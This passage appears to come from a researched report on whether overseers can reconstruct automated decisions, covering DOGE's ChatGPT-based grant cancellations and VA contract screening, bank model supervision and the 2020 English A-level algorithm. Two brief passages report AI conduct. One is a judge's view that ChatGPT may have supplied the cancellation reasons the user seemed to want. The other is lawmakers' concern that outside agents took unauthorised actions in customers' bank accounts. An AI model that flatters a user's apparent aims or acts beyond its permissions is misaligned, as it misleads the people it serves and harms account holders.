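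Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read any of the applications. ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. It also labelled a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". An anthology of Holocaust stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union also received the label, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

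McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that the user wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. Fox could easily have tested for this by also asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI and counting how often he got yes to both questions. The words "at all" also made a yes more likely, since almost any work of history touches on some group of people.

The human check had very little effect. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. He still asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded in the same email, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

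McDonald had lost control of the decision to two men in their twenties, and it isn't clear how much the software decided. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared about 40 from the Biden years, so roughly 97% of the grants lost their funding. Before ChatGPT was used, Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". An NEH official testified that the aim later widened to anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

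On that evidence, many of the grants would probably have been cancelled even without ChatGPT, which mainly supplied a stated reason for each cancellation. But McMahon listed ChatGPT's answers among the ways DOGE selected grants. Those answers must also have mattered most for the projects that the agency's own staff had cleared.

The recipients knew within days that they had lost their grants, but they learned how the decision was made only much later. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the official record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, she did not yet know that ChatGPT had been used. In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and Fox and Cavanaugh testified in January 2026, according to the website of the American Council of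 Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs.

Once the spreadsheets were in court, they showed more about the stated reasons than most paper files do. They contained each project's description and ChatGPT's answer, and the wording of the question was known. A clerk who skimmed the same descriptions and wrote "cancel" beside them would have left far less to examine.

The government also argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", WTOP News reports. Her order cancels the termination letters but does not require the government to pay immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear in July when the money would arrive.

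### The veterans' contracts

DOGE also used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. President Trump had ordered a review of the department's contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, wrote a program to find contracts the department could do without, which he called "munchable".

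The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the model's instructions, which were to mark any contract that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". That judgement required knowledge that neither the model nor Lavingia had. The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to 'munch' Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims* points out that the model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is a few pages, so a later clause tying the work to patients could not affect the answer. Lavingia finished the first version on his second day, with the help of AI, according to Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program to Tear Up Veterans Affairs*. One contract that the program marked and the department later cancelled was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device.

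Lavingia admitted that mistakes had been made, but said that the department cancelled nothing "without human review" and that he had only passed on a list with the munchable contracts at the top. The VA's press secretary defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Yet many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had only a few hours to make their case, and one email limited them to 255 characters, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To 'Munch' Veterans Affairs Contracts*. Those conditions may have changed by the time the program was in use, so they don't prove that nobody checked its list properly.

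ProPublica reports that members of Congress repeatedly asked the department for a list of the contracts it had cancelled and received incomplete and inaccurate lists. Democratic members of the Senate committee for veterans counted 655 cancelled contracts themselves, dozens more than the department had disclosed. That figure covers all cancellations, and nobody has published how many began with the program.

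The instruction to the AI was therefore the most readable part of the process. According to the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Lavingia published it in full, so any citizen can see how badly it defined patient care. The missing information was about people: who received the list, what they checked, and why they cancelled one contract and kept another.

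### Whether managers or machines hid the errors

One way to separate secrecy from complexity is to ask whether the error would have come out sooner if everyone could have read and understood the software from the first day.

Robodebt's failures stayed hidden mostly for reasons other than technical opacity. Income averaging can be explained in one sentence, and government lawyers understood it well enough in 2014 to advise against it. Officials did not tell the ministers who approved the scheme about the averaging or the legal advice, and when they gave the advice to the Ombudsman, they included a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In the Dutch affair, a readable model might have let people discover earlier that citizenship counted against applicants. But it would not have changed the law that let the authority demand the full benefit back, or how the courts interpreted that law.

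Complexity mattered more at the Post Office. A sub-postmaster with a false shortfall could not search the software for the bug that caused it, and being able to do so might have kept some out of court. But the Post Office could ask the supplier's engineers, and according to Williams some of its senior people already knew of bugs. In Michigan, claimants often did not know why the agency accused them. A clear letter could have told them, regardless of how the software worked.

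Much of the concealment was the official secrecy that Weber described a century ago, which weakens the claim that automation makes institutions opaque. The remedies are also old ones, such as orders to produce documents, testimony under oath and penalties for misleading an ombudsman. When investigators had those powers, they could reconstruct what happened. Nothing in the Robodebt documents was beyond human understanding, so Harari's comparison with horses does not fit the case.

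The same facts can also support the claim. If a cabinet, an ombudsman and several audits can miss a simple mistake in a written rule, they are unlikely to do better with a model that has no written rule to check. Lawyers could give firm advice on Robodebt because someone could describe the rule to them. If the department had used a learned model that tended to overestimate the income of casual workers, there might have been no rule to show a lawyer and no memo for a royal commission to find. Managers might have had nothing to hide, because they would not have known about the error either.

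Automation also made the old secrecy more damaging, because software can repeat a mistake without the many clerks a dishonest manager in a paper office would need. Some of those clerks may object, as McDonald did over the grants. People also tend to believe a computer's figures over a shopkeeper's word, which is how the Post Office could insist for so long that its data were correct.

How much weight each side deserves depends on whether future failures will resemble these. For institutions that use written rules, the cases are good evidence that disclosure and honest officials would prevent most of the harm. They provide much less evidence about learned models, because such a model played a leading role only in the Dutch affair, where the law also caused much of the harm. The DOGE cases fall in between, because the instructions were in plain English but not even Fox could say how ChatGPT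 interpreted "DEI".

### Failures that nobody has found

All of these cases became public, so they cannot show how many others stayed hidden. Four known scandals are consistent with a total of five, if the public learned of 80% of them, or of forty, if it learned of 10%. Niu's comparison of recorded AI failures in ten countries has the same problem.

The known cases are probably also unusual. Each produced a letter, a debt or a prosecution, so the victims knew the institution had done something to them. Many had thousands of fellow victims, enough for a class action or a television series about their complaints. If a program puts someone's application in the slow queue and they give up waiting, they have no decision to appeal. Someone who never hears of a benefit because a model ranked them as unlikely to qualify doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

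An overseer can roughly estimate how many faults remain hidden by comparing two separate searches, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose auditors find 20 serious faults in a government's systems and journalists find 15, including 5 that the auditors also found. The journalists found a quarter of the faults that the auditors knew about. If they found a quarter of all faults, there are 60 (15 × 4). The two groups together found 30, so another 30 remain hidden.

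The method works only if neither search influences the other. If the journalists took their leads from the auditors, and both groups found 10 of the same faults instead of 5, the estimate would drop to 30 faults in total, with 5 still hidden, although the real number had not changed. The estimate will also be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find. Auditors and journalists both start from complaints, so to find the applicant who gave up in the slow queue, someone has to draw old files at random and decide them again.

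## Banks: whether lending decisions and models can be explained to supervisors

A large bank has a better chance of finding a fault in its software early than a benefits office, which may discover one only when claimants complain. The bank keeps a list of its models, has them checked by people who didn't build them, and lets government examiners inspect the results. It also finds out which borrowers repaid, whereas a benefits office may never learn which of the people it suspected had done anything wrong. If overseers can't reconstruct the reasons for a bank's decisions, they will probably struggle to do so in most other institutions too.

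### Harari's warning to central bankers

In May 2024 Harari spoke at the innovation summit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024) quotes him as saying that perhaps 1% of the population really understands how the financial system works. He asked what would happen if AI made finance so complicated that nobody understood it, including presidents, prime ministers and central bankers. Voters could then hold nobody accountable for financial decisions, which he called "really the end of democracy". He recommended building good institutions.

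The 1% figure is a guess, and accountability has never required most people to understand finance. One percent of British adults would be about half a million people, far more than work in bank supervision. The argument depends on whether supervisors are among the people who understand it.

In a working outline for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that a society understands more than any of its members because people trust experts, and institutions support that trust. He argues that AI agents could undermine this arrangement by learning how humans think and respond while humans remain unable to understand or predict the agents. This is a theory, and one way to test it is to check whether bank examiners can still find out what a bank's systems do.

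Harari also draws a comparison with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the securities behind the financial crisis of 2007–08. In November 2023 he said few people understood them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article from the British Christian charity CARE. A CDO pools many loans, or bonds backed by loans, and divides the income into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only if losses are very large.

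Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose house prices have a 1 in 10 chance of collapsing, and each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting if they collapse and a 2% chance if they don't. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top layer now has about a 1 in 10 chance of losing money.

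The mistake was roughly of this kind, and a person can understand it in a few minutes. Some investors understood it and bet against the securities. The rating agencies that judged the securities safe were paid by the banks selling them, so they had little reason to look harder. The crisis is good evidence that finance can become too complicated for many of the people responsible for it, but it happened without AI, and experts could explain it afterwards. A learned model might make such an error harder to find, because the model can rely on a pattern that nobody has written down as an assumption. Supervisors would then have to find the error by testing the model.

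### How examiners check a bank's models

From 2011, American supervisors worked from a guidance letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which keeps the main steps:

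1. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand the risks of each one.
2. Independent experts normally validate a model before the bank first uses it. They examine its assumptions and data, and need enough standing in the bank to force a change.
3. The bank monitors the model by comparing its predictions with what happens. If the model gives 2,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 100 should default. If 108 do, that could easily be chance, but 180 would mean that the model needs correcting.
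4. Examiners can read the inventory and the validation reports and question the staff. The bank's internal auditors check whether the earlier steps are rigorous.

This routine suits learned models fairly well. Where validators can't usefully evaluate a model's theory, the agencies suggest measuring how it uses its inputs or comparing it with other models. Validators can also test predictions against repayments, even if they can't state the model's conditions in words. Burrell, in a classification of kinds of opacity, recommends this kind of testing as the remedy for complexity.

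However, the new guidance is narrower than the old. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that SR 11-7 had no size threshold, whereas the agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with over US$30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). Lenders were already using statistical scores when that guidance was written, before today's AI existed.

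The agencies exclude two kinds of software from their definition of a "model", one of which is simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that divided a customer's annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, could probably argue that this was arithmetic and needed no validation under the guidance.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which covers language models and AI agents. A footnote describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to control them through general risk management. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed that the guidance applies only to traditional models and basic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies planned to issue a formal request for information about banks' use of the newer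 systems.

One loan can involve both kinds of system. Suppose a language model extracts a self-employed applicant's income from her accounts and passes it to a traditional scoring model. The language model reports US$48,000 as US$4,800, and the bank refuses the loan. The scoring model calculated correctly from the figure it received, and its validation report may be excellent. SR 26-2 covers the quality of a model's inputs, so a careful validator could find the error, but the guidance does not cover the language model that made it.

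Examiners began asking about these systems before they had a framework for them. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that examiners were asking banks to map where they use AI in lending and identity checks, and to say whether they have "kill switches". By October they were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

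On 4 November the OCC published a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework calls these technologies "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires the term. Examiners sort each use into one of four tiers, mainly by what happens if it goes wrong and how freely it can act. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

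| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (April 2026) | OCC framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Withdrawn | Guidance without enforceable standards | Aid for examiners, with no new requirements |
| **Banks** | No size threshold | Mainly those with over US$30 billion in assets | Those the OCC supervises |
| **Language models and agents** | Written before today's systems | Excluded | Main subject |

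The framework addresses weaknesses in human review. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to stop an action, and that approving many cases quickly can make review ineffective. The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier keeps changing it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, so its effect will depend on what examiners choose to ask. State bank supervisors had issued a separate framework in September.

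### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in a 2022 circular that this duty also applies when they use complex algorithms, so a lender that cannot identify its reasons should not use the model for refusals.

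The reasons can be very short, though. The official commentary on the rule suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and a letter may contain little more than "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". An applicant who reads this knows where to look for a mistake, but not how much more income would have been enough.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them only in certain circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents, and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, credit-scoring companies could argue that these rules did not apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

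In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weights as a trade secret. Without the ruling, an applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

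National courts therefore have to establish whether a bank's staff really decide or merely follow the score.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned what a scoring company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

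If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The judgment therefore also makes scoring more open to overseers, who can see material the applicant may never receive. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and imposes further duties.

### One refusal in numbers

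Lenders often use Shapley values to find the reasons behind a learned model's score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants. In lending, the participants are facts about the applicant.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for a typical applicant. Low income alone raises the risk to 14%, a missed payment alone raises it to 16%, and the two together raise it to 30%. The effect of each factor depends on which one the calculation adds first, so the method averages each factor's effect over both orders.

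| Order | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 points (10 to 14) | 16 points (14 to 30) |
| Missed payment first | 14 points (16 to 30) | 6 points (10 to 16) |
| **Average** | **9 points** | **11 points** |

The two averages add up to the full 20-point gap between the typical applicant and this one. The applicant can see from them that both facts counted against her, the missed payment slightly more. A lender could use them to rank the reasons in an American refusal letter.

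However, one fact alone would add only 4 points, and the other only 6. The remaining 10 points arise because both facts apply to her, and the method assigns half of them to each fact. The finished explanation doesn't show that half of the extra risk came from the combination.

The explanation also doesn't tell her what would have changed the decision. If the missed payment turns out to be a clerical error, her risk falls by 16 points to 14%, although the Shapley value might lead her to expect a fall of 11. Whether that is enough depends on the lender's limit:

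- With a limit of 20%, correcting either fact would get her the loan, since her risk would be 14% or 16%.
- With a limit of 15%, only removing the missed payment would be enough.
- With a limit of 12%, neither change would be enough by itself.

The Shapley values are 9 and 11 in all three cases. A lender that followed the Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would instead tell her how her risk changes when the data change, which is much more useful for deciding whether to dispute a record or apply again.

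The explanation also depends on the starting point. If the lender compares her with other people on low incomes, whose risk is 14%, the missed payment accounts for all 16 extra percentage points and her income for none. Both explanations describe the same model accurately. A supervisor comparing refusals across banks therefore has to ask which typical applicant each bank uses as its starting point.

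With ten facts there are about 3.6 million possible orders, so lenders use shortcuts or estimates. Even an exact calculation explains only the model's prediction. It can't show that the payment was really late, or that 30% of people like her default.

### What surveys and parliament found

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published a survey in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms were using AI, up from 75% in 2024. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the group of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 of the firms. The survey also includes firms other than banks.

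In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI technologies they use, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, and the problem seemed worse where another company supplied the system. This is worrying for anyone who relies on banks to explain their models to supervisors. But the figure is self-reported, so a firm with good validators may admit to gaps that a careless firm hasn't noticed.

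Reliance on suppliers has grown since then. Lewis Silkin reports that outside companies supplied 39% of AI systems in the 2026 survey and 53% of those the firms considered most important. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the firms' relationships with providers of that kind. For suppliers of access to AI models, the top three's share was 54%. Many firms said they would find it hard to replace their cloud provider, but only a minority had tested a plan for doing so.

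The same concentration appears worldwide. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other regulators. It found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI models. Among regulators, 56% listed models that nobody can see into or explain as a leading risk, and only 20% described their own use of AI as advanced, compared with 40% of the industry. More of the firms were young fintech companies than traditional institutions, so the figures for firms may overstate adoption at an ordinary bank.

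An applicant whom one bank misjudges can usually try another, but if both banks buy the same score from one supplier, the second may repeat the error. Suppliers can also keep their code and data from the banks. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand how a bought model works and monitor its results, though it may have less information about that model than about its own.

Firms and regulators also disagree about who should answer for mistakes. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents. The OCC holds a bank responsible even when the AI belongs to a supplier's supplier with which the bank has no contract.

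In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened. The report was published in January after an inquiry that received 84 written submissions. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists opaque decisions and the exclusion of disadvantaged customers among the harms the committee identified. According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the committee wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted detailed FCA guidance by the end of the year, including on how well senior managers should understand the AI they are responsible for.

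In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, based partly on tests with firms. Some firms set up controls only after they began using a system, or failed to adapt their monitoring when the system changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA now expects firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee the same month that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI.

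### AI agents in banks

In the British survey, 80% of firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents recommended actions and left the decision to a person. Firms were willing to use them for programming, internal work and messages to customers. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

Only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. If that figure also comes from the 105 full responses, it means about two firms. But counting firms can give the wrong impression, because the ten largest users in the survey ran 62% of all the important AI systems.

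In the Cambridge survey, 52% of firms were using or testing agents, including 29% still at the pilot stage. Harari's statement that banks already have AIs deciding on loans therefore fits credit scores much better than agents. In the same survey, 54% of firms were using or testing AI to model credit risk.

The position may change soon. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's spring risk report as saying that banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative AI and agents for important financial decisions. In Britain, firms have entered several trials of payments by AI agents in the FCA's testing programme.

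Customers can also bring AI agents into a bank. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions lawmakers' concern about reports that outside companies' agents had taken unauthorised actions in people's accounts. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's records may show an ordinary instruction from the customer. An inventory of the bank's own models would not help an examiner find the cause.

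Supervisors are also automating their work. The FCA is developing an agent to help it supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their trades, which might let it notice problems that its staff would never have time to find. But if a bank uses a language model to write its validation reports and a supervisor uses another to summarise them, somebody still needs to check the model being validated.

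### Whether supervisors see documents or behaviour

Banks are arguably the best-documented users of models. Their examiners can demand model inventories that the public never sees, and many models can be checked against whether borrowers repay or default. The claim that overseers can't reconstruct the reasons for a decision is mostly wrong for traditional credit models at large banks. A competent examiner with access to such a model can obtain its inputs, run it again and compare its predictions with years of repayments.

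Much of this evidence comes from the bank, however. A validation report describes the tests that the bank chose to run. Examiners can question those choices, but they need time and experience to do so well. American agencies have fewer experienced examiners after staff cuts, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. The agencies have also decided to concentrate on financial risks rather than process and documentation. That might free examiners from checking whether forms are complete, or it might leave them with less documentation and no other way to find out what a model does.

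Bank supervisors also have a different concern from the applicant. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", and a bank can treat some people badly without losing much money. Suppose a model predicts 400 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, and 400 occur. Among the 1,000 who had recently moved house, it predicted 100 defaults, but only 40 occurred. Among the other 9,000, it predicted 300, and 360 occurred. The model greatly overestimated the risk of lending to people who had moved, even though its total was right. Some of them will have paid too much interest, and the bank will have refused loans to others.

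Repayment records can't show whether a model was right to refuse applicants, because the bank never lent them money. To find out, the bank could lend US$1,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse for a 30% risk of default. If the model is right, about 60 will default. If only 20 do, the bank has been turning away people who would have repaid. If the model is right and the bank recovers nothing from those who default, the experiment will cost about US$60,000. A bank therefore has little reason to run it unless it expects to find profitable customers or a supervisor insists.

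Supervisors can test a model's behaviour more easily with invented applications. If a bank's documents state that its model ignores missed payments more than five years old, an examiner can prepare 200 pairs of applications that differ only in such a payment. If a fixed scoring model makes different decisions within even a few pairs, the documents are wrong. For a language model, the examiner would need to run each application many times and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

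## Universities: admissions, grading and misconduct decisions

Several bodies oversee a university, each seeing a different part of its work, and none is equivalent to a bank examiner. Universities also rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done on the course.

### Who can demand reasons from a university

Names and powers differ between countries, but most universities answer to some version of these five bodies:

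| Overseer | What it checks | What it can usually see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Academic senate**, made up mostly of academics | Rules for admission, teaching and assessment | Policies, statistics and committee papers | Seldom looks at single cases |
| **Governing board** | Money, legal compliance and senior managers | Almost anything managers hold, including contracts | Many members are outsiders who meet a few times a year |
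| **Ombudsman** | Complaints from individual students | The file on the case | Usually can't replace an examiner's academic judgement |
| **Accreditor** | Whether courses meet a standard | The university's self-assessment and samples of work | Visits every few years |
| **Court** | Whether the university obeyed the law and its own procedures | Any relevant document it orders the university to produce | Somebody has to sue first |

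Courts and ombudsmen generally leave marks to academics because they regard a mark as an expert opinion. If software proposed the mark, an overseer can reasonably ask which academic formed that opinion and what they based it on.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

Many places at English universities depend on A levels, the exams that school leavers take at about 18. Universities typically make offers conditional on certain grades, so a single grade can decide whether an applicant gets in. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains what it did.

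Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.

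The model therefore took the order of the students from the teachers and the number of grades from the school's past results. For each grade, it calculated the share of the class that should reach that grade or better:

expected share = past share + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the school's past students who would have reached the grade if they had done as well as students nationally with similar earlier exam results. The figure *q* is the same share for the class of 2020. The factor *r* reduces the adjustment if many students have no earlier results on record. A stronger class than usual therefore raised the school's expected results, but a student's own earlier results did not determine their grade.

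Ofqual gives the example of a class of 35 at a school where 42.7% of past students got a B or better. With *p* at 38.3%, *q* at 43.7% and *r* at 0.89, the expected share getting a B or better is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%. That is 16.6 students, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got at least a B. The model also predicted that 3.1% of the class would fail, which is about one student, so the student ranked 35th failed, whatever grade the teacher had proposed. These grades were provisional, because a later step moved some students near a grade boundary up or down to bring national results into line.

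Percentages like these mean little for a class of four. Ofqual measured class size with the harmonic mean of the number of students entered in 2020 and the number entered in earlier years, which stays low if either number is low. If this mean was below 5, students received their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution. In between, Ofqual mixed the two. A class of 8 at a school with 24 earlier students has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12)/(15 − 5), or 30%.

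Teachers tended to grade generously, so students in small classes gained. Ofqual foresaw this but decided not to lower everyone else's grades to compensate. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics, where 9% of schools had small classes, the difference was 0.4 points. Small classes are common in private schools, so a defensible statistical choice also favoured many students who already had advantages.

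The process lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers had proposed, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About 25,000 fell by two grades or more. These reductions were hard to see in the national totals, because the share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. That figure includes every grade that was lowered by one, although a drop of one grade was enough to lose a university place.

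### How the model ended within days

Ofqual published the details of the model on 13 August, the day students received their results, and outsiders began checking it immediately. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) examined how the model treated subjects with small entries, using the technical manual and other people's analyses of it. Its analysts first thought that one step worked against larger schools, but acknowledged on 17 August that they were wrong. Anyone with the manual could have found the mistake, which is a good sign that the method was open to inspection.

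Students were protesting in the streets by then. On 17 August Ofqual dropped the model and let students keep their teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) acknowledges that the approach "did not command public confidence" and mentions the public apology by Roger Taylor, its former chair.

This case counts strongly against the claim that overseers can't reconstruct an automated decision or reverse it in time. But publication on results day came too late to prevent the harm. In AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020), Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society said that the lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened public trust in statistics. Ofqual later published computer code too, but according to Education Business' *Code used to calculate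 qualification grades in summer 2020 published*, the exam boards were responsible for the final code on their own systems. A student who wanted to check a grade exactly would therefore have needed the board's version.

This decision was easier to notice than most automated decisions, because hundreds of thousands of people got their results on the same morning and many could compare them with a teacher's prediction. The reversal also depended on Ofqual already having a teacher's grade for every student. If it had asked only for rankings, it would have had nothing to replace the model's grades with. The reversal left universities with far more students who had met their offers than they had planned for.

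The protest may also have discouraged better uses of statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, reviewed the models used across the United Kingdom. Its *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* expresses concern that public bodies have become less willing to use models because they fear a public backlash. That fear might also lead them to say less about the models they do use.

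### Seven years of GRADE in Texas

From 2013 to 2020, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used an admissions model that attracted little public attention for most of that time. *GRADE*, an article about the system in an AI journal, explains that the department received too many doctoral applications for a traditional review. The model, also called GRADE, learned from past admissions to predict how likely the committee was to accept each new applicant. It gave a score like a human reviewer's and listed the features that had influenced the score most. Reviewers could then concentrate on the doubtful cases. By the developers' own evaluation, the system cut reviewing time by at least 74%.

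A model of this kind counts as accurate if it matches the committee's earlier decisions, but this doesn't show that it picks the best students. Suppose a committee used to admit 20 of every 100 applicants from famous universities, but only 10 of every 100 equally able applicants from less famous ones. A model that reproduced those decisions would pass its accuracy test, and applicants from less famous universities would still be half as likely to be admitted.

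Accounts of how GRADE ended differ slightly. *No more AI for application assessments*, in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports that the department gave it up after a doctoral student, Yasmeen Musthafa, criticised it on Twitter. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the university announced it had dropped the tool just as the developers were giving a lecture about it and drawing criticism. The decision may therefore have come before the criticism, which may have prompted only the announcement.

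Anyone could read the article on GRADE years before the controversy, and the system gave reviewers an explanation for each score, which many human committees don't. But publication in a technical journal doesn't tell applicants that a model has scored them. A rejected applicant also had no teacher's grade to compare the result with, and most people who apply to a competitive programme expect to be rejected.

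There appears to be no public estimate of how many applicants GRADE wrongly kept out. The department could have estimated the number by having reviewers judge a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores, though this would have missed any bias the reviewers shared with the model.

### Essays and course content since 2025

Newer admissions systems read applicants' writing. At an Ontario university, applicants to competitive programmes often have averages in the mid-to-high 90s, so the university also considers an application form. Tech Newsday's *Ontario university uses AI and alumni to review competitive applications* reports that trained alumni score the forms without seeing who wrote them, and that the university was adding an independent AI assessment. An overseer could compare the two sets of scores, provided the alumni don't see the AI's first.

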